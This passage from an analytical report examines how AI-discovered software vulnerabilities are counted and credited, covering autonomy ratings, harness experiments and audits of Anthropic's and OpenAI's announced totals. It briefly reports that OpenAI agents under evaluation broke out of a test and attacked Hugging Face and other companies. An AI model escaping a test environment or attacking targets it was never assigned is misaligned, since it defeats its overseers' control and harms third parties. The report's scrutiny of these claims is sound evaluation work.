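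A more basic objection, from the software-testing site DevelopSense, is that whether something is a bug depends on what somebody wants from the program, so bugs aren't things in the world like animals. For vulnerabilities, a shared definition partly answers this if both searches use it, preferably with the same maintainers judging the results.

If two searches use similar models on the same code, the estimated number of flaws is probably best treated as a minimum, and the calculated recall as a maximum. This assumes that false findings have been removed and the rest matched carefully.

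### What a checkable report should state

For outsiders to judge a count, the developer should publish at least:

- how many projects it searched and how it chose them, including those where it found nothing
- the model and harness it used, the number of runs, and the rule for stopping
- the full model cost, including failed runs, and the hours people spent choosing targets and checking findings
- how many candidates the system produced, how many staff discarded, and how many reports they sent
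- how many reports maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, fixed as ordinary bugs, marked as duplicates, rejected or left unanswered by a given date

Heelan's post covers much of this for one target, but not the cost or the hours. XBOW gives the verdicts but leaves out the number of targets. TitanCA's developers report how many targets they had, but not the rejections.

Coordinated disclosure restricts what developers can say about an unpatched flaw, but nothing on the list requires them to describe one. XBOW published its breakdown of verdicts without revealing the flaws behind most of them. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a developer searched 50 projects and that maintainers rejected 40 reports. Reporting on a very small search carries more risk, because announcing a critical flaw in one named program would show attackers where to look. In that case the developer can combine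 the result with others or wait for the patch.

Cryptographic fingerprints like Anthropic's help when details must stay secret for now. A fingerprint can later prove that the developer had the document when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real. A developer could still hide its failures by publishing fingerprints only for its best findings. If it publishes one for every report it sends, including those that maintainers later reject, outsiders can check the total number of reports as well as the successes once the embargoes end.

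## Dividing the credit between model, surrounding software and people

Two developers can report the same number of projects, runs and confirmed flaws, and both can say that AI found the flaws, even if they relied on their models to very different degrees. One may have started an agent on a repository and left it alone, while the other may have had engineers pick the files, write the prompts and throw out most of the results.

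At least six kinds of human work can disappear behind that phrase:

- People choose the target. Clues from Google's threat-intelligence group led Big Sleep to the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965.
- They narrow the code. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines that he knew contained a flaw.
- They build the harness, such as the pipeline that OpenAI used to test exploits on Linux.
- They write the prompts. In Naptime's tests, one extra sentence greatly raised a small model's score.
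- They discard false alarms. XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's findings before submitting them.
- They write the report and sometimes the fix, as Microsoft's researchers did in the pilot with GitHub.

Narrowing the code by hand should reduce the model's share of the credit more than a reusable harness does, even if the harness took longer to build. A harness can be used for thousands of searches, but someone has to pick the right 3,300 lines again for each flaw, and whoever does that already knows much of the answer.

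### Levels of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. They apply it separately to four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it, writing a patch and checking a patch.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Take every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Plan the task and specify the steps |
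| A3 | Plans and runs the task | Prepare each target, or step in when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choose the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods | Nothing within the task |

A separate scale, from C0 to C3, records how often the results hold up. If most of them don't, the rating is C0 and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most results hold up, and at C2 they do so as often as an expert's would, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. C3 means the same precision as C2, but on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

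The evidence also gets a grade. E1 is the developer's own report, E2 is a report with details that outsiders can check, such as advisories or logs, and E3 is confirmation by an independent party. If a developer claims, without details, that its agent searched a given program unaided and was right 92% of the time, the claim would be rated A4 and C2 at grade E1.

The scale rates the whole system, so a rating doesn't show how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness. An agent might reach A4 because the model is excellent, or because engineers spent a year on the software around a mediocre model.

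### When a later check is part of the work

Lbath and colleagues argue that having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower a system's autonomy level, because this check is how they measure correctness. That is reasonable if rejected results count against the system. By May 2026, for example, outside firms had assessed 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6%, and the other 165 or so lowered the model's score.

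The rule overrates an agent when people remove its false candidates before anyone calculates the score. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, 100 of them real. If maintainers judged them all, its precision would be 10%, which is C0, and it would get no autonomy level for discovery. If the developer's staff first discarded 890 false candidates and sent the remaining 110, maintainers would confirm 100 of those, or 91%, and the agent would appear to have reached A4 and C2, even though it had done the same work.

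A similar problem affects the survey's own timeline. Its earliest A4 result for discovery, from June 2025, is that recipients judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed those reports before submitting them. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say that without XBOW the date moves to August 2025. The two-month shift matters little to the history, but the same problem could greatly change a single product's rating.

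A better rule would be that a human check leaves the autonomy level unchanged only if the candidates it rejects still count in the correctness figure. Otherwise people are doing part of the validation, which the framework already treats as a separate task. A check can also become an intervention if people use its results to improve later runs, as OpenAI did when its reviewers found exploits that used the wrong flaw and tightened the agents' instructions.

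### What the survey found, and how

For discovery, the highest rating rose as follows:

| Date | Rating | System | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A3, C1 | Vulnhuntr | E2 |
| May 2025 | A3, C2 | RepoAudit | E2 |
| June 2025 | A4, C1 | XBOW | E1 |
| August 2025 | A4, C2 | An agent for Android apps | E2 |
| May 2026 | A4, C3 | Mythos Preview | E3 |
| July 2026 | A5, C1 | OpenAI agents under evaluation | E3 |

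The last row refers to the agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face and other companies, so nobody had asked them to choose their own targets. Patching reached A4 in October 2025. The evidence is weakest for checking patches, where most of it consists of the developers' own claims.

Lbath and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to produce these ratings. They collected 53,057 sources, and a small language model ranked the relevant recent ones. Claude agents then read the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the results and supported each value with a quote. A script found 99.6% of the quotes word for word in the sources, so few were invented, though the agents may have misread some. Other Claude agents scored each combination of task and access tier (how widely the system was available) twice, and some argued for higher or lower ratings.

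Two of the authors then checked the results by scoring 16 combinations themselves, and they agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. They wrote down their scoring preferences, the agents rescored everything, and the authors then agreed on 15 of the 16. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents were now following the authors' preferences and the authors were reviewing the agents' answers rather than scoring independently.

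All the scoring agents ran on Anthropic's models, and one of the highest ratings went to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The authors' review and the outside firms' verdicts reduce the risk of bias, but repeating the scoring with another company's model would have been useful. The survey is also a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

Its conclusion about open-weight models, which anyone can download, needs particular caution. The direct evidence that these models have reached A4 and C2 comes from one study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026). It confirmed 94.5% of the security findings from one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 100 findings over two runs on one codebase, but only about 74% of those from another version. The study used reviews by other models and working proofs of concept to decide which findings were real, without maintainers'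 verdicts.

### Changing one part at a time

A tester can measure what a model contributes by swapping the model and keeping everything else the same. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which covers version 2.0 of Snyk's benchmark, includes such a comparison in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the same prompt and effort setting, Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that Sonnet 5 missed, and Sonnet 5 found two that Opus 5 missed. The gap was much wider in DeepSec, an open-source scanner. Given the same list of candidates, one model found 37 of the 56 vulnerabilities and another found just one.

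Changing the harness while keeping the same model measures how much the surrounding software contributes. On 19 applications, replacing the prompt of a built-in security review raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 83 to 93 of 105 and cut the cost by 37%, though this was a single run.

Studies outside security suggest that models usually matter more than harnesses, but not always. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a benchmark on which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8 points. Twelve scores would span a wider range than five by chance alone, and such studies typically run each combination of model and harness only once or twice. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

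A tester can also vary how much help people give. The model might receive the faulty function, then the whole file, then the whole repository, with or without a hint about the type of flaw. In Heelan's tests, o3's hit rate fell from 8% to 1% when he supplied more code.

### Twenty-four models on one codebase

Galea Curmi and Wilde varied both the model and the harness while testing a production program, codenamed Conduit, that passes requests to language models. They used DeepSec, in which pattern matching picks out suspicious files, a model investigates them, and the same model rechecks its findings in a new session. DeepSec selected about 150 of Conduit's files. The flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorised published reports of them.

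The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each. They grouped the findings by root cause and checked them, which left 265 distinct security flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found the most, averaging 121 per run. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 11.5. The share of findings that failed the checks ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%.

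No model found all 265 flaws. GLM-5.3 found 160 of them, or 60%, over its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were each found by only one model. Conduit presumably has more flaws that all 24 models missed, so GLM-5.3's recall is at most 60%.

For the harness experiment, the researchers gave four models a minimal prompt to find vulnerabilities, then a long engineered prompt with a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. They also tried adding six kinds of information about the code. The main one was a map, built with the analysis tool CodeQL, showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters.

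| Average flaws per run | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the change from the first column to the last. Weighted by severity, the gain was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5, so the weaker models gained more. But this comparison changes the prompt and adds the map at the same time. As the researchers also point out, the middle column shows that changing the prompt helped all four models, and that adding the map then helped only Gemma.

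The counts also varied between runs. With the map, GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other, while GPT-5.5 found ten fewer than with the minimal prompt in one run and ten more in the other. The models ran in different agent programs, so part of the difference between their results may come from that software.

The table also shows that the model's share of the credit depends on the harness, so no fixed percentage applies across harnesses. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GPT-5.5 adds 49.5 flaws under the minimal prompt, over three times the 15 it adds under the engineered one.

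### Mixed work in Patch the Planet

Most programmes that look for real flaws don't separate the contributions in this way. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began Patch the Planet in June 2026 to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives enough detail to divide some of the work:

| Job | Engineers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Agreed priorities with the maintainers | Picked which parts of a program to test next |
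| Building a fuzzing lab | Set the objectives and refined the prompts | Extended the tests to new code and dropped weak candidates |
| Finding variants of old flaws | Built the pipeline and confirmed the strongest results by hand | Searched for related flaws and filtered out likely false alarms |
| Comparing programs that follow the same protocol | Reviewed the candidates that remained | Wrote the code connecting each program to the test |
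| Reporting | Reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and corrected severity | Helped with analysis and documentation |
| Patching | Developed and submitted patches | Helped write and test them |

Maintainers decided which patches to accept. In several of these jobs, the models did more than follow prescribed steps, but engineers continued to set goals and improve the prompts. That probably puts the fuzzing work at A3.

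The engineers' review before each report both measured and filtered the models' findings. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, and says the value of this review "cannot be understated", presumably meaning overstated. It doesn't say how many findings the engineers rejected or how many hours they spent. The programme's total of over 2,000 reports is therefore a joint result of engineers and models, and is little guide to what the models would have achieved alone.

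Trail of Bits engineers used the models to build the fuzzing lab in under a day, and the company estimates that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. This is good evidence that the models saved a lot of time, though the estimate comes from a partner in the programme. To learn whether the models also helped the engineers find flaws they would otherwise have missed, one would have to compare similar engineers working on similar projects with and without the models.

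### AISLE's test of smaller models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased flaws including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. The FreeBSD flaw let a stranger take full control of machines running a file-sharing service. AISLE, which sells a competing system, then tried much smaller models on both flaws.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports that all eight models tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked it out fully, Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B labelled the code secure.

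AISLE's staff isolated the faulty function for the models and, in the FreeBSD case, told them that its input came from the network. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. Each model answered a single request without tools. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs", but these models did not have to search for the faulty code.

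After a reader objected, AISLE also showed seven of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, most of them three times. The models wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 trials. GPT-OSS-20b gave the same verdict on the faulty and repaired functions every time, so its verdict couldn't be used to tell them apart. It did understand part of the code, because it correctly calculated how much space the function had left. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every trial on both versions. In a real search, where nearly all the code is safe, the other models' false alarms could far outnumber their real finds, as with TitanCA's filter.

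Fort acknowledges that the tests give an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search. He argues that a good harness would narrow down the code anyway and filter the results, so a developer could run cheap models over the whole codebase. This is plausible for memory errors, which a sanitizer can check, but less convincing for flaws in program logic. Anthropic's harness also narrowed down the code for Mythos Preview by instructing each agent to concentrate on one file, but without any prior information about which file contained the flaw.

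Recognising a flaw in preselected code is therefore only part of finding it, and sometimes the easier part. Gemma 4 31B was one of the eight models that recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave it 21 files from C and C++ projects, each with a known flaw. It identified the flaw in four files with the basic harness and five with the code map, while GPT-5.5 identified 14 and 15 respectively. On Conduit, where nobody knew the flaws beforehand, Gemma found about a quarter as many as GPT-5.5 with the same prompt.

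Fort's broader claim that open models can find real flaws has better support, because GLM-5.3 is open-weight and found more flaws in Conduit than any other model. The evidence is weak only for the smallest open models. A direct test of Fort's comparison would be to run the small models and Mythos Preview through the same harness on all of OpenBSD, with the same number of runs and no hints.

In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's working system. As evidence for the system, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* cites an April 2026 OpenSSL release for which AISLE received five CVE credits and Anthropic one. That is a fair sign that AISLE's models, software and staff together can find serious flaws, but it doesn't show how much of the work the models did.

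### Credits in CVE records

The organisation that issues a CVE record can include a list of credits in it. Each entry gives a name and may also give a role, such as finder, reporter, coordinator, tool or developer of the fix.

Similar work can therefore be credited to an AI system or to a person. curl's record for the cookie flaw lists Big Sleep as the finder. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran their pipeline on other software, and its findings led to CVEs in Axios and python-multipart, two widely used libraries. The public advisories for those flaws list one of the researchers as a reporter. Someone searching for the names of AI systems would count the curl flaw but could easily miss the other two.

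Counting by company can cause the opposite mistake. Lbath and colleagues include records that credit the company operating an AI system, so a flaw that a company employee found by hand could count as an AI discovery.

Developers also vary in whom or what they credit. OpenAI writes that "our models" identified a flaw in OpenBSD, that its researchers found five in Chrome, and that researchers at the security company Calif used Codex to find several in FreeBSD. The wording may reflect real differences in who did the work, but OpenAI doesn't explain them.

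Listing the person as finder and the AI system as tool would make more of these cases visible. But a person who chose the faulty function and wrote ten prompts would get the same credit as one who only started the agent. Readers can tell them apart only if the finder describes the work in the advisory or a separate account.

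## The counts announced by AI developers, checked against public records

Credits in public records can't show exactly how many vulnerabilities AI systems have found, but outsiders can compare developers' totals with what maintainers and auditors have recorded. Anthropic gets most of this scrutiny because it has announced some of the largest totals and publishes many of the figures behind them.

### Announcements in 2025 and 2026

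The announced totals have grown enormously since mid-2025, but the developers were not all counting the same thing:

| Date | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | XBOW: nearly 1,060 | Reports sent through HackerOne |
| August 2025 | Google: 20 | Big Sleep findings that an expert had checked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: more than 500 | Claude Opus 4.6 findings that the company was still triaging |
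| April 2026 | Anthropic: "thousands" | Mythos Preview findings, most of them rated high or critical only by the model |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: 23,019 | Mythos Preview's candidates in open-source projects |
| May 2026 | Glasswing partners: more than 10,000 | High or critical flaws that partners say they found in their own software |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Trail of Bits: "hundreds" | Security issues in 19 open-source projects |
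| November 2026 | OpenAI: 948 | Linux flaws with a working root exploit |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: 37,966 | Candidates from all its Claude models |

Anthropic was still working through triage and disclosure with maintainers when it announced the 500 findings in February, according to TechInformed's *anthropic adds ai vulnerability scanning to claude code*. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude had found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities, but did not include that caveat.

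Anthropic also gave a smaller number with much better support. Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs from Opus 4.6, all of them real. If both accounts describe the same search, Anthropic could have announced 112 bugs, 22 vulnerabilities or 14 high-severity vulnerabilities.

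The April claim about Mythos Preview relied on a small sample. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified "thousands" more high- and critical-severity flaws in open-source and commercial software. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues said that if the rest were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Outsiders could check very little of this because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws.

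OpenAI launched a security agent called Aardvark in late 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI published several counts of vulnerabilities and exploits found by its models. For Linux, it counted 24 exploits that give an ordinary user root access and eight proofs of concept for information leaks. It left out hundreds of other Linux issues for which the model hadn't automatically produced a proof. It also listed 34 FreeBSD vulnerabilities that its own researchers had confirmed, five exploitable flaws in Chrome and more than ten in Safari.

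Developers also use "patched" to mean different things. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's pipeline had validated and patched the Linux flaws. Agents wrote those patches as proposals, which people still had to review before the kernel's maintainers saw them. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched only once the software's maintainer has released a fix.

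### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

On 22 May Anthropic published its first detailed figures, after scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview:

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| Rated high or critical by Claude | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
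| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | about 530 | not a share of the 1,094 |
| High or critical, patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that went to maintainers without review and whose high or critical ratings came only from Claude, so the 530 are not simply part of the 1,094 above them. The other 355 or so had been reviewed, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws waiting to be reported. These two groups total about 1,182, or about 88 more than the 1,094. Reviewers may have raised the severity of some findings that Claude had rated lower, or Anthropic may have used Claude's rating where it had no other.

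Almost all the findings the reviewers checked were ones that Claude had rated severe. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day listed 1,900 reviewed findings across all severities. Subtracting the 1,752 severe ones leaves about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates that Claude had rated medium or low. The 90.6% figure is therefore almost no evidence about those candidates, which make up nearly three quarters of the headline total.

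### The projection of nearly 3,900

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. That figure comes from applying the share of findings that reviewers confirmed as severe (1,094 of 1,752) to all 6,202 that Claude had rated high or critical, which gives 3,873.

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings would prove severe as often as the 1,752 that people had assessed. If reviewers had drawn the 1,752 at random, chance would move the projection by only about 120 either way. But Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most severe, so the rest may well prove severe less often. At half the rate, the total would be about 2,480. The projection also counts findings, so any flaw that Claude reported twice would count twice.

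The April claim used the same kind of extrapolation, and the first 198 reports, on which it was based, were evidently a poor guide to later ones. The contractors had agreed exactly with 89% of Claude's ratings in those reports. Of the 1,587 findings confirmed as real by May, only 1,094 (69%) kept a high or critical rating, so exact agreement on that group can't have been higher than 69%.

Later reviews support the assumption that most of the remaining findings were real. Between May and November, outside firms reviewed another 4,476 findings of all severities and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%, a higher rate than in May. Other Claude models produced some of these findings, however, so the rate may not apply to the May backlog. The totals also don't show how many of the 4,283 the firms considered severe.

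A random sample would have been a better basis for the projection. The firms could have estimated the severe share to within about five percentage points by rating 400 findings drawn at random from the 4,450.

### The partners' ten thousand

Anthropic's May update also announced a separate count of "more than ten thousand" high- or critical-severity flaws. This count comes from about 50 organisations that used Mythos Preview, mostly to search software they build or maintain themselves. Anthropic credits the total to "we and our approximately 50 partners" in the opening, but to the partners alone in a later passage. The projection of 3,900 explicitly excludes flaws found for partners.

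Adding the two counts would mix different kinds of evidence. Anthropic published the number of reviews, rejections and patches for its open-source findings, but not for the partners' findings. It is unclear who rated the flaws high or critical, or whether every partner used the same scale.

Two partners provide some detail. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team judged the false-positive rate to be lower than that of human testers, but Anthropic doesn't give the rate. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This is the best supported of the partners' results because the owner of the code accepted and fixed the flaws, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were severe.

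Public records are consistent with a large increase in the flaws that companies find in their own code. Lbath and colleagues found that three vendors had shipped fixes for their own software at many times their earlier rate. These records can't confirm a total of ten thousand, because companies may fix flaws without announcing them and may have found some with other tools.

### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

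By 2 November the number of candidates had risen to 37,966. In the November audit, VulnCheck complains that only 7,349 of them (19.4%) are public. Even that figure overstates how much is public, because Anthropic's ledger entries don't name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes. Before then, they show only a fingerprint, some dates, a status and severity ratings.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
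|---|---|
| Disclosed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Pre-disclosure | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

"Disclosed" means Anthropic has told the maintainer, not the public. Infosecurity Magazine subtracted the duplicates and withdrawn entries and described the remaining 5,276 as validated, real vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sent most of them without outside review, and it warns that those unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

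VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%, because the ledger has far more duplicates and withdrawn entries than fixes. But a duplicate or withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false positive.

A larger discrepancy is in the number of confirmed findings still waiting to be reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings and Anthropic had reported 1,862 through that channel, leaving 4,147. The ledger is supposed to include findings that Anthropic plans to report, but only 193 were waiting there. Some of the 4,147 may be duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, and some may have reached maintainers directly. Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because of limited capacity, but it doesn't explain why so few of them appear in the ledger.

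### Whether maintainers fixed 217 flaws or 629

VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes and the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard have the same date. Lbath and colleagues count 464 fixes among the reports that a firm had reviewed and 165 among those sent directly, which add up to the dashboard's 629.

The ledger probably has the lower number because it doesn't mark a flaw as fixed when the patch comes out. Its "disclosed" and "fixed" entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported. About 410 patched flaws must therefore still have the label "disclosed". Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before revealing details, and it may leave the label unchanged until then. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation, but the ledger has been behind the dashboard since the start:

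| Approximate date | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to June 2026 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September 2026 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November 2026 | 629 | 217 |

The waiting period can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, so a 45-day wait would have ended for all of them by late October. At least 204 of them still weren't marked as fixed on 2 November. Some maintainers may have asked for more time, but slow record-keeping seems a more likely explanation. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and Garrity had found other mismatches between its lists in September.

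VulnCheck reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that fixes had "stalled". The dashboard's patch count rose by 208 in the same period, or more than 20 a week, about the same pace as over the summer. By 2 November, patches had reached 12.4% of the reports sent to maintainers. VulnCheck has good reason to complain about the ledger, but there is only weak evidence that maintainers stopped fixing the flaws Anthropic reported.

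### Anthropic's reasons for the low number of patches

Anthropic didn't respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on the November audit. It had given its reasons in May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws.

Anthropic's first explanation was that it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period and that it expected many more patches soon. This was reasonable in May but much weaker by November. Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reports across 281 projects on 22 May, and all of them were more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, 967 of the 1,596 (61%) would have been unpatched. Some of the reports later turned out to be duplicates, but even if a third were, about 40% of the rest would still have been unpatched.

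Anthropic also wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only bugs that maintainers had already patched. The programme was six weeks old, so the average left out any bug that needed three months to patch.

Another reason was that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to find the fix itself, and it uses Claude to look. It presumably misses some, so 629 is probably too low, although Claude could also inflate the count by mistaking an unrelated change for a fix.

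Anthropic's main explanation is that people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as its models find them. The figures support this. From 22 May to 2 November, Claude produced 14,947 new candidates, more than three times the 4,476 that the outside firms reviewed. At that pace, the firms would need over three years to review the 31,590 still waiting, even if Claude found nothing more.

Anthropic hadn't reported thousands of findings that firms had already confirmed. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain this, but maintainers' limited capacity explains part of it. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. The low number of reports is therefore partly deliberate, since sending everything at once would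 raise the total but anger maintainers more.

### Unreviewed reports and the move to OSS Scanner

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every report before it went to a maintainer. They said Anthropic might have to relax this rule and promised to announce any change. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports (71%) without outside review. It disclosed this and said the maintainers had asked for those reports.

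The November dashboard is less clear about whether maintainers asked for the reports that skipped the firms' review. It says Anthropic reports some vulnerabilities directly, without that independent check, and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask for untriaged findings. That suggests some maintainers received such reports without asking for them. Anthropic's policy still says a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each report, although 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had skipped the firms' review by November. Anthropic's own staff may have looked at some of them.

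Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service inspired by Google's OSS-Fuzz, on 8 October. OSS Scanner leaves triage to the maintainers who request a scan, and Anthropic said at launch that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service is opt-in, but curl's mostly negative verdicts on the scanner's first reports suggest that triage can be a lot of work for projects that use it.

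Anthropic also said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. On 2 November, the dashboard listed 3,225 direct reports, about 1,800 fewer. Anthropic attributes the drop to duplicates of its own findings and to withdrawals. Since September, the ledger had gained 1,668 duplicates and 174 withdrawn entries, a total of 1,842, which is close to the size of the drop. More than a third of the unverified reports announced in October had apparently been removed from the count within a month.

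### Schneier's criticism and VulnCheck's interests

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, criticised the May figures in a blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He accepted that the programme was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but pointed out that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." His main complaint was that Anthropic wouldn't release the details and expected readers to trust it.

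The embargo and the shortage of maintainers' time could explain the low number of patches. The complaint about trust is stronger, because Anthropic hired the outside firms that confirmed the findings, and readers can't inspect most of the firms' verdicts.

Schneier also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, calling it "just not true". A commenter, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he complained was missing. Drake was right that missing data can't prove either side's case.

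Some of the missing information has since appeared. In June VulnCheck noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April. By November the dashboard's public list included it. Anthropic has published no similar record of the partners' ten thousand findings, so Schneier's complaint still applies fully to them.

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and attacks, so it benefits if customers think that AI developers' own records are unreliable. Garrity's September audit ends with an advertisement for its products. Most of VulnCheck's counts come from public pages that anyone can check, so this commercial interest is no reason to dismiss them. But it is a reason to be careful with descriptions such as "damning", especially when VulnCheck compares fixes with candidates that no maintainer has received. Garrity also says repeatedly that AI is a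 valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities, and that his dispute is with Anthropic's claims.

### Patch the Planet's totals

OpenAI and Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet to deliver fixes as well as findings. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says its engineers covered 19 projects in the first week and, unlike people who file a report and leave, "showed up with the patches". Readers can use the programme's public totals to check how often the engineers have supplied patches.

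| Date | Findings | Patches written | Patches merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2026 | 1,995 | 679 | 466 |
| Later, undated | 2,036 | 679 | 466 |
| November 2026 | 2,118 | – | 506 |

The October figures come from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), a Brazilian news report, and cover 68 projects. Engineers had written patches for about a third of the findings, leaving 1,316 without one, and maintainers had accepted 69% of the patches. The November figures come from Lbath and colleagues, who put the share of reports fixed at 24%, close to the 25% for the Anthropic reports that outside firms had reviewed.

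Some of the 2,118 reports weren't real or weren't accepted. The undated row comes from a copy of the public dashboard, where Trail of Bits calls its findings "potential bugs" and says the total includes reports closed during triage. The dashboard divides the 2,036 findings into 466 with a merged fix, 213 with a proposed fix and 1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed". These three groups add up to the full total, so any closed reports must be in one of them, most likely the last. The 1,357 therefore can't safely all be treated as confirmed, despite the label.

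The dashboard doesn't show how many reports maintainers closed. OpenAI says that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it. If maintainers closed some of the reports anyway, they may have disagreed with the engineers about what counts as a security problem, or the engineers may have missed a duplicate.

Merged fixes can also introduce new problems. In a study published on 21 October, Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 merged changes and found 21 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. This is at most about one regression for every six changes. Sixteen affected how the software behaved, one made it slower, and four broke builds or tests. According to the company, none weakened a security protection. The study was internal and didn't compare these changes with fixes written entirely by people, so it can't show whether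 the models made regressions more likely.

At least one of the programme's finds has strong outside support. OpenAI says that the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw. PHP's maintainers then fixed it.

### Developments after 2 November

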